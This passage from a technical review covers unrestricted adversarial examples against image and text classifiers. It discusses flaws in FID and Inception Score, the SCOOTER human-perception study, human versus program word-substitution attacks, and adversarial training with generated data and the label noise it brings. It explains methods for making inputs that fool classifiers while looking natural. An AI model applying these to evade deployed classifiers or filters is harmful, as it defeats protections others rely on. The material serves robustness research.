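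DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, ran a similar test on 10,000 pictures of simple shapes. They swapped the descriptions of pairs of pictures that differed only in position, size or orientation, until 30% of the pictures had the wrong description. FID stayed constant throughout because it depends only on the images.

One remedy is to compute FID separately for each class, so that images requested as 4s are compared only with real 4s. DeVries and colleagues propose another, which is to attach the label to the image's features before computing the distance. In the example with swapped digits, suppose a single feature is 1 if the top of the digit is closed and 0 if it is open, and the label is 0 for a 4 and 1 for a 9. The real pairs of feature and label are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the generated pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The feature has the same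 mean and spread in both sets, so the distance computed on it alone is 0. The joint distance is 1, because feature and label rise together in the real set and move in opposite directions in the generated one.

Both remedies work when a generator produces images that are plainly of the wrong class. They are less reliable on adversarial images because they depend on a network's features, and an image made to fool one network may also fool another. Separate scores for each class also need many images per class, because small sets inflate the scores.

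### Inception Score and perplexity

The Inception Score uses the same network's class probabilities instead of its features:

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y))]).

Here p(y | x) is Inception's list of class probabilities for one image, and p(y) is the average of these lists over all generated images. The score is high if Inception assigns most of the probability for each image to one class and the images cover many classes. It runs from 1, when every image gets the same list, to 1,000, the number of ImageNet classes. If Inception assigns each image to one class with probability 1 and the images fall evenly into ten classes, the score is 10.

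The Inception Score is calculated without real images, so a generator can outscore them. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives an example with two classes of numbers, drawn from overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. A generator that produces only huge negative and huge positive numbers gets the maximum score of 2, because the class of each number is clear. The real data score lower because many real numbers lie near zero, where the class is unclear. The AC-GAN of Shu and colleagues outscored real handwriting in a similar way, by leaving out ambiguous digits.

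The score is even less meaningful for pictures unlike those in ImageNet. In *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017), a set of severely broken faces scored 2.58, which was higher than the scores of generators that worked well and not far below the 3.29 of real photographs. Barratt and Sharma also scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with three versions of Inception and got results from 9.7 to 11.2, a difference that could be mistaken for an improvement if it appeared between two generators.

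For text, the usual automatic measure is perplexity, which is low for predictable text. It depends on the average log-probability of the words, so one odd word affects it less in a longer text. Suppose that replacing "gripping" with "grasping" in "The plot is gripping from start to finish" makes the fourth word a thousand times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The perplexity of this eight-word sentence becomes 2.4 times as high. If the sentence is part of a 200-word review, the same replacement raises the review's perplexity by only 3.5%, though a reader may notice the odd word just as easily.

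Perplexity also does not show whether a change to a text alters its label. "Tedious" is about as predictable as "gripping" in that sentence, but it reverses the opinion. A text with lower perplexity is not necessarily more like human writing, either. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, GPT-4o's rewrites of political statements had lower perplexity than the human-written originals.

### How SCOOTER tests for visible changes

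Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER because earlier papers had described their attacks as imperceptible on the strength of automatic scores or small human tests. Their definition starts from an image x that has exactly one correct class, which the classifier f recognises. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image alone, or by steering f towards a second object that really is in the picture. An altered image x′ is then an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

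- Most people give x′ the same class as x.
- The classifier f gives x′ a different class.
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks and Δ is the largest difference that still counts as negligible.

The last condition compares altered images with their source photographs, not with an ideal of photographic quality. Many ImageNet pictures are old, with low resolution and poor lighting, and an altered image may share these faults.

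The researchers chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed a single ImageNet object and had no watermarks, filters or other visible edits. They attacked a ResNet-50 with adversarial training that classified all of these photographs correctly. Such a classifier resists tiny changes, so the attacks had to make larger ones, which makes the test harder to pass than it would be with an ordinary classifier.

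Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and had to report fluent English and normal colour vision. They then had to answer all five images in a colour-vision test correctly. Next they saw six pairs of pictures, in which the researchers had edited one picture by hand, and had to identify the edited one in at least five pairs. In the first experiment, 17 of the 128 people who started failed the colour test and 16 failed the pairs. Some of those who failed the colour test were probably careless rather than colour-blind, since many never chose the answer "I don't see a digit".

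In the main task, each person rated 50 real photographs, 50 altered images from one attack and six attention checks, one picture at a time. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Anyone who failed two attention checks was excluded. The six experiments together had 346 valid participants, who gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and 17,300 to altered images.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. For example, a measured gap of 0.15 would pass if the uncertainty were 0.03 either way, but not if it were 0.1, because the true gap could then be 0.25. An ordinary significance test would not suit this purpose because it tests for a difference, and finding none may only mean that the study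 was too small.

The margin of 0.2 comes from chance variation in average ratings between groups of participants. Simulations using the first three experiments formed 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each attack. The average rating of the same real photographs differed from its overall value by up to 0.19, depending only on who was in the group.

### None of the six attacks passed

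Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. For each attack, the table gives the share of photographs on which it caused an error, the average rating of its successful images, and the average rating of the real photographs that the same people saw.

| Attack | What it does | Success rate | Altered images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation everywhere | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
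| cAdv | recolours parts with a colouring network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours parts with colours common in real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | changes the latent, guided by attention maps | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | samples errors from a model fitted to stay near the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | searches a diffusion model's latent space | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

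Even the smallest gap, AdvPP's, is more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, a related form of which won a 2021 contest, was built to transfer between classifiers. It also failed, with a gap of 1.01, and fooled the classifier with only 3.6% of the photographs.

Fazlija and colleagues expected more sophisticated attacks to look better, but this was only partly true. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. Among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack tended to smooth textures and damage any writing in the picture, AdvPP to bend background objects, and ACA to produce a new, rather abstract image that only vaguely resembled the original.

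AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the real photographs, which scored 0.59 and 0.72 in those experiments but at least 0.92 in the others. Participants took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the other experiments. An attack can therefore narrow the gap between the scores of real and generated images both by producing more realistic images and by making people doubt the real ones.

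The table suggests a trade-off between fooling the classifier and hiding the changes, although the researchers conclude that the two are unrelated. Attacks that fooled the classifier more often also tended to be easier to spot (the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.71), though six attacks are too few to establish this. Among the images of a single attack, however, the number of other classifiers that an image fooled had almost no relation to its human rating, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08.

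These people had practised spotting edits on examples, knew that some images were altered, and could earn a place on a leaderboard. Someone who comes across one of these pictures on a website would probably notice less.

### GPT-4o and the automatic scores

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215. Fazlija and colleagues also gave nearly the same instructions as the human participants received to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles images and text, which cost less than $5 for 2,966 images. GPT-4o gave real photographs an average score of 1.81 and marked at least 88% of the images from SemanticAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack as modified. For the attacks with the smallest gaps, it marked only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. GPT-4o is therefore a cheap way to reject crude attacks, but it isn't useful for confirming that an attack's images pass as real.

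The distances between image sets matched people's judgments much less closely. On a Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2, a newer network than Inception, Natural Color Fool had by far the best score (147) and AdvPP the worst (1,865), but people ranked the two in the opposite order. A combined ranking over eight automatic measures also put Natural Color Fool first and AdvPP and ACA last.

Part of this disagreement may come from the size of the image sets. Each distance was computed from all of an attack's successful images, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool but only 241 for AdvPP, and small sets inflate Fréchet distances. The larger the set, the lower the distance, with cAdv as the only exception among the six. The result is a good reason to distrust comparisons of Fréchet distance between attacks, but weaker evidence that the measure gives better scores to garish colours.

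Scores for single images avoid this problem. The researchers tested 15 that compare an altered image with its original, and TOPIQ, a learned quality score, agreed with people most consistently. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but at most 0.14 for the other four attacks. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the weak correlations, since rated images from Natural Color Fool averaged fewer than two ratings each. But it doesn't explain the correlation of only 0.10 for AdvPP, whose images had about ten ratings each.

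### What SCOOTER leaves out

The largest omission is images generated from scratch, which Fazlija and colleagues excluded because their definition requires an original photograph. But the rating task doesn't need an original, because participants see altered images and real photographs separately and may never see both versions of a picture. Researchers could use the same equivalence test to compare generated images of tigers with real photographs of tigers, after changing "modified" to "generated" in the instructions. The nearest existing evidence is Song and colleagues' side-by-side test, in which people picked out the generated digit about three-quarters of the time.

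SCOOTER also didn't test whether the images kept their original labels, which is the first condition of its own definition. Participants rated how modified an image looked but didn't name its class. Label preservation is especially uncertain for ACA because its images are so abstract. All six attacks were untargeted and were run against one classifier. The participants were mostly young, with a median age of 29.

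### Changing words by hand and by program

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether people make more natural attacks than programs do. They had 43 crowd workers attack a RoBERTa classifier that labelled film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change they saw the classifier's new label and its confidence. Four programs attacked the same 170 reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results on five-point scales.

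Crowd workers fooled the classifier with 48.8% of the reviews under rules about meaning and grammar, compared with 86% without those rules. Language processing researchers did worse than the crowd workers under the same rules.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept their sentiment | Fall in naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
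| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The last two columns cover only reviews that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment. Multiplying the two percentages in each row shows that the workers produced a usable example from roughly 28% of the reviews, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. So the workers broke the rule about meaning far more often than the programs did, even though they understood the reviews.

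Among successful attacks, human-written examples did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program. A nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that two groups are equal, which is why Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test. Fewer than 50 human examples were left for this comparison, and the data are compatible with a difference of more than one standard deviation between people and the Genetic attack.

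The average of 10.9 queries also understates how many the human attackers used. The interface highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, and Mozes and colleagues did not count the queries needed for this. Measuring a word's importance means removing it and running the classifier again, so highlighting a 200-word review once takes about 200 queries. Counting these would bring the human figure close to BAE's 293. People were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes for four reviews.

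A single strange word can have little effect on a review's naturalness rating. One review called a film one of the "dullest" its writer had seen and scored 4.5 out of 5. A worker changed the word to "simplest" and made one other substitution, and the new version scored 4.3. BAE's version used "liest", which isn't a word, and still scored 3.7. Across all reviews, BAE added about four grammatical errors per text, far more than any other attacker, yet its successful examples lost only 0.2 points for naturalness. The raters judged whole reviews from a website where people write informally, so a clumsy word may have seemed normal.

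### Stories that a language model rewrote

Large language models seldom produce words like "liest", but a fluent text may still differ from the one it replaces. Pfründer and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories to fool a lie detector, then used a formula to estimate how many years of schooling each text required. Human rewrites raised the estimate by two to four years, and Llama's by seven to nine. A program using this estimate and other simple features of the language, such as the number of sentences, could tell originals from rewrites about 80% of the time. The test mixed human and machine rewrites, so it doesn't show how recognisable Llama's were on their own.

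In one published pair, the original describes a breakfast with a niece in short, chatty sentences. Llama's version has them "savoring the treat" and ends with a wish to "create lasting memories". A person could have written this, so it could occur as a real input, but it doesn't resemble the original. The raters in this study judged meaning rather than authorship, as did those in the studies by Cen and colleagues and by Przybyła and colleagues, so it is unknown whether readers would suspect a machine. To test authorship, researchers would mix such rewrites with human texts and ask people which ones a machine had written, much as SCOOTER mixed altered images with real photographs.

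## Training classifiers on the generated examples

A developer can turn these attacks on their own classifier f and use the inputs that fool it as new training data. The loop has four steps:

1. Ask the generator for inputs of chosen classes.
2. Keep those that f assigns to a different class.
3. Add them to the training data, labelled with the class requested.
4. Train f again, then return to step 1 with the new f.

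When an attack slightly alters existing images instead of generating new ones, training on the altered images is ordinary adversarial training. Step 3 assumes that each input shows the requested class. A wrong label wastes one attempt for an attacker, but here f learns the wrong label.

### What a wrong label teaches

If a quarter of the generated examples had the wrong label, an attacker would still have three working examples out of every four. A developer who added them to the training set would get three useful corrections for every example that trains f to misclassify an input it had classified correctly.

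For example, a generator asked for a 4 might draw a 9 whose top is not quite closed. f correctly classifies it as a 9, but the training loop adds it to the training data as a 4. Suppose the ordinary data contain 30 such 9s and the training loop adds 50 more labelled "4". The usual training loss is lowest when f's probabilities match the shares of the labels, so f should now give these digits a 62.5% probability of being a 4. f has then started to misclassify real 9s, but a program that compares its predictions with the requested classes would record an improvement.

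Selecting the examples with the highest loss under f makes this worse. An example's loss is −log of the probability that f gives to its label. If f gives a correct label a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.9, but if f gives a clear 9 labelled "4" a 0.1% probability of being a 4, the loss is 6.9. Sorting by loss therefore tends to put the wrong labels at the top. If 25 of 100 examples were mislabelled and 20 of them were among the 50 with the highest loss, keeping only those 50 would raise the mislabelled share from 25% to 40%.

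Repeating the loop of generating examples and training f on them can also raise the share of mislabeled examples among those f appears to get wrong, because f's real errors become rarer while the generator's labeling mistakes do not. This share may later fall without the labels improving, because f has learned the wrong ones and no longer disagrees with them.

Wrong labels can also make a classifier easier to attack. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that, on a simple two-class digit task, networks flexible enough to memorise wrong training labels became more vulnerable to small perturbations as the share of wrong labels grew. To fit a 0 labelled "1", the network has to classify that image as a 1, and a small perturbation is then enough to make it misclassify similar, correctly labelled 0s. Stopping training early reduced this vulnerability because the network had not yet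 memorised the wrong labels.

Even ordinary adversarial training introduces label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that an altered image keeps the original's label even though the alteration may have made it less typical of its class. They use this to explain robust overfitting, in which a classifier's robustness on new images gets worse late in training. Automatically adjusting the labels reduced the overfitting across several models and datasets. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) adds that larger perturbations produce more label noise.

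### Over 90% on reviews from the same generator

Ren and colleagues tried one round of adversarial training with film reviews generated by their conditional autoencoder. For Rotten Tomatoes, they added 4,000 generated reviews to the training set of TextCNN, the classifier they had attacked, and kept 1,000 for testing. For IMDB, they added 8,000 and kept 2,000. The generated test reviews had all fooled the original classifier, so accuracy on them started at 0. After retraining, it rose to over 90%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same.

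The training and test reviews came from the same generator, so the experiment does not show that TextCNN would resist a different one. TextCNN might not even have learned more about what distinguishes the two classes. The old classifier had mislabelled every generated review, so the requested class was always the opposite of its prediction. The retrained classifier could therefore score 100% by recognising the generator's style and reversing its usual prediction, without any change in its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Testing it on generated reviews that the old classifier had labelled correctly would show whether it uses this shortcut, because the shortcut would get them wrong.

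The labels are another reason for doubt. Judging by hand checks of validity at the strongest attack setting, 17% to 27% of the reviews that fooled TextCNN did not clearly belong to the requested class. If all of these belonged to the other class, a classifier that agreed with people would score only 73% to 83% on such a test. A score above 90% would then mean that TextCNN had learned some of the wrong labels. This is only a suspicion, because the hand checks were small and many of the invalid reviews may have been too garbled to have a class.

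It is less surprising that accuracy on ordinary reviews held up. Generated reviews made up about a third of the enlarged RT training set, so even if a quarter of them were mislabeled, those would make up only about 8% of the set.

Ren and colleagues also compared reviews written from scratch with rewrites of the training reviews, using equal numbers of each. Rewriting produces at most one example per original, so they had to make the attack stronger to get enough successes, which made the text less fluent. Writing from scratch has no such limit, so they could use a weak attack, generate more reviews and keep the ones that worked. The resulting reviews were more fluent and gave similar accuracy on the held-out generated reviews.

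One round of retraining may also do little against a generator that adapts, since Dunn and colleagues' newly tuned digit generators still fooled a classifier after 30 rounds.

### Learning which changes keep the label

One way to limit wrong labels is to have the generator learn from pairs of inputs that are known to share a label. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, did this with a conditional autoencoder. (They also built one of the certified digit classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked.) The condition is an image x instead of a class, and the autoencoder learns to produce a changed version x̃, such as the same photograph in fog. Training maximises

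E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x)).

These are the usual two terms of a variational autoencoder's loss with the signs reversed, except that the encoder's z now has to stay close to what the model expects from x alone. After training, the decoder g defines a set of allowed changes to each image:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

with z rescaled to have a standard normal distribution. The classifier then trains against the worst member of this set, by minimising

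E[ max over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(g(z, x)), y) ],

where ℓ is the classification loss and y the label of x. The search for a harmful z resembles latent search, but it stays within changes like those in the pairs.

Wong and Kolter prove that, for each real pair, a well-trained autoencoder of this kind can closely reproduce x̃ using some allowed z, and that random values of z also give good approximations on average. This does not guarantee that everything in S(x) still shows the class of x. For example, the set may contain a combination of fog and blur that hides the object. The labels are much more reliable than in free generation, but people would still have to inspect the worst cases to be sure.

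They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with twelve corruptions, including blur and weather effects. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent. The "new corruptions" are three that were left out of training. The last two columns give accuracy after a search for the worst z within each radius. Half of the real corruptions had latent codes within a radius of 3.9, and three-quarters within 10.2.

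| Training data | Ordinary images | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case, 3.9 | Worst case, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random outputs of the decoder | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst outputs of the decoder | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on the decoder's worst outputs raised accuracy on the new corruptions from 68.1% to 89.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.6 points. Testing on new corruptions gives better evidence than testing on the same generator's outputs, although the new corruptions came from the same three broad families (blur, weather and digital effects) as the known ones.

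Training on random decoder outputs worked nearly as well on new corruptions (89.6%), so most of the gain did not depend on searching for hard examples. The search made a clear difference only in the worst case at the larger radius. The worst-case test uses the same decoder as the training, so it favours both classifiers trained on the decoder's outputs.

Wong and Kolter also trained classifiers to identify the material at each point in photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 kinds of lighting. The correct answer does not change with the lighting. Adversarial training with the decoder was less accurate than training on the real photographs under ordinary lighting changes (41.7% versus 45.2%), but more accurate under the worst lighting the decoder could produce (35.4% versus 27.1%).

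### A language model that reweights real text

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid new wrong labels altogether, because their classifier never trains on generated text. They start from the problem

min over θ, max over q, of E[ℓ(x, y, θ)], with (x, y) drawn from q,

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The adversary chooses a distribution q of labelled texts on which the classifier does badly, and the classifier tries to do well even there. The adversary is a small language model based on the design of GPT-2, and it receives the label as a marker in front of the text. It has to stay close to the real distribution p, as measured by KL(q ‖ p).

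The obvious approach is to let the language model write labelled texts and train the classifier on them. Michel and colleagues decided against this because the classifier would learn from invalid examples whenever the language model produced any. Instead, the classifier minimises

E[ (q(x, y) / q₀(x, y)) · ℓ(x, y, θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from the real training data.

Here q₀ is the language model before adversarial training. If the adversary assigns a favourable review three times the probability that q₀ does, that review counts three times as much in the classifier's training, but its text and label stay the same.

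The adversary trains on the same real texts and weights each in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the text's loss. With their usual setting of τ = 0.01, a text whose loss is higher by 0.05 gets about 150 times the weight. Mislabelled texts in the dataset also have high losses, so the method could emphasise them. A language model partly protects against this because it tends to raise the probability of similar texts together, rather than that of one odd example.

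In a controlled test, 95% of the unfavourable film reviews and 5% of the favourable ones had "so ," added at the start. A classifier that looks only for this marker gets 95% of reviews right on average but fails completely on favourable reviews that have it. Ordinary training produced a similar result, with an average accuracy of 95.1% but only 2.2% on the worst of the four combinations of label and marker. Using the language model as adversary raised accuracy on the worst group to 35.0% but lowered the average to 84.2%. A simpler method that reweights examples without a language model reached 28.1% on the worst group, with a higher average of 92.5%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the language model's advantage on the worst group is uncertain.

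The saved adversaries were also useful for deciding when to stop training. In one test, the version of the classifier with the best average accuracy had 0% accuracy on the worst group. The version with the lowest loss against its worst saved adversary had about 32%, and choosing it didn't require identifying the groups.

For toxic language detection, Michel and colleagues grouped 25,000 tweets by label and by variety of English, which another classifier had estimated. Training with the adversary raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.2% to 69.1% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. On a larger dataset, accuracy on the worst group rose from 19.6% to 30.3%, while average accuracy fell slightly.

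The experiments showing these gains tested changes in the mix of real texts and did not include adversarial examples. Reweighting adds no new sentences to the training data, so it cannot prepare the classifier for an attacker whose generator writes sentences unlike any in that data. Wong and Kolter's decoder does produce new inputs, but only for kinds of change for which someone has already collected paired examples.

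### A contest open to any image

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to test defences against attacks that the defences' designers had not foreseen. Defenders would submit a classifier that told birds from bicycles and could also abstain. Attackers would receive its code and weights and could submit any image. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) lists new bird pictures from a generative model as one option.

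A single confident error broke a defence if all the human judges agreed on the image's class. To stop classifiers from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary images. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that went unbroken for 90 days.

The contest would also have worked as a public version of the training loop. The organisers planned to publish each week's attack images, and every new defence had to withstand all the earlier images. Because the labels would have been checked, defenders could have trained on these images without relying on the label that an attacker or a generator had intended.

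A warm-up before the main contest used fixed attacks, at first small perturbations, rotations and shifts, and later also common corruptions. Each classifier was scored on the 80% of images on which it was most confident. An undefended ImageNet classifier got 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images right but at most 4% of those with optimised perturbations. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained classifier that scored 100% on every attack. Brown and colleagues then wrote that they were verifying the result and preparing to launch the full contest.

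The main contest apparently never began. A 2024 copy of the project page on the software index Ecosyste.ms still carried a status note from April 2020. According to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a record updated in December 2025, the code was last changed in September 2020. The perfect warm-up score therefore has the same limitation as Ren and colleagues' result, because the defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had predicted that some entries would succeed by specialising in the fixed attacks.

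### Attacks left out of training

Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can still be vulnerable to types of attack they were not trained on. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adversarial training works against the types of attack used in training. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes unseen attacks as a major remaining challenge and notes that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also cites work in which generated images, even unrealistic ones, made adversarial training more effective.

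Jiang and colleagues tested four image classifiers that had been adversarially trained on small perturbations. The classifiers misclassified between 3% and 9% of ordinary photographs. Their error rates rose to between 15% and 23% when the photographs were altered to fool a different classifier using cAdv, an older attack that recolours parts of a picture. SAE, the other older attack in the comparison, raised the error rates to between 20% and 39%. Neither attack had access to the four classifiers, so an attacker who could query them would probably do better.

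Much recent work on text generates training examples to improve overall accuracy, without looking for inputs that fool a particular classifier. *ToxiGAN* generates toxic texts of a requested class and uses neutral texts from a language model to keep their meaning from drifting. Classifiers trained with its output had the best average F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, on four hate speech benchmarks. This shows that generated text of the right class can be useful training data, but benchmark F1 does not measure resistance to attacks.

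Keeping the labels right is a central problem in this work too. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, concludes that preserving class structure matters more than diversity. One method it compares prompts a language model to paraphrase a labelled sentence without changing its emotion, and another prompts for a new sentence in the same category as a few examples. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) has a language model extend a text in both directions, then instructs it to write a new version that keeps the label. Another language model checks whether the label still fits.

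*SALAD* (2025) deliberately uses rewrites that change the label. For example, a language model turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, which is added to the training data as unfavourable. In an attack, such a rewrite would count as a false success, but training on it with its new label can teach the classifier which words decide the class. This works only if the label has really changed, and *SALAD* notes that many such methods need people or another model to verify the texts.
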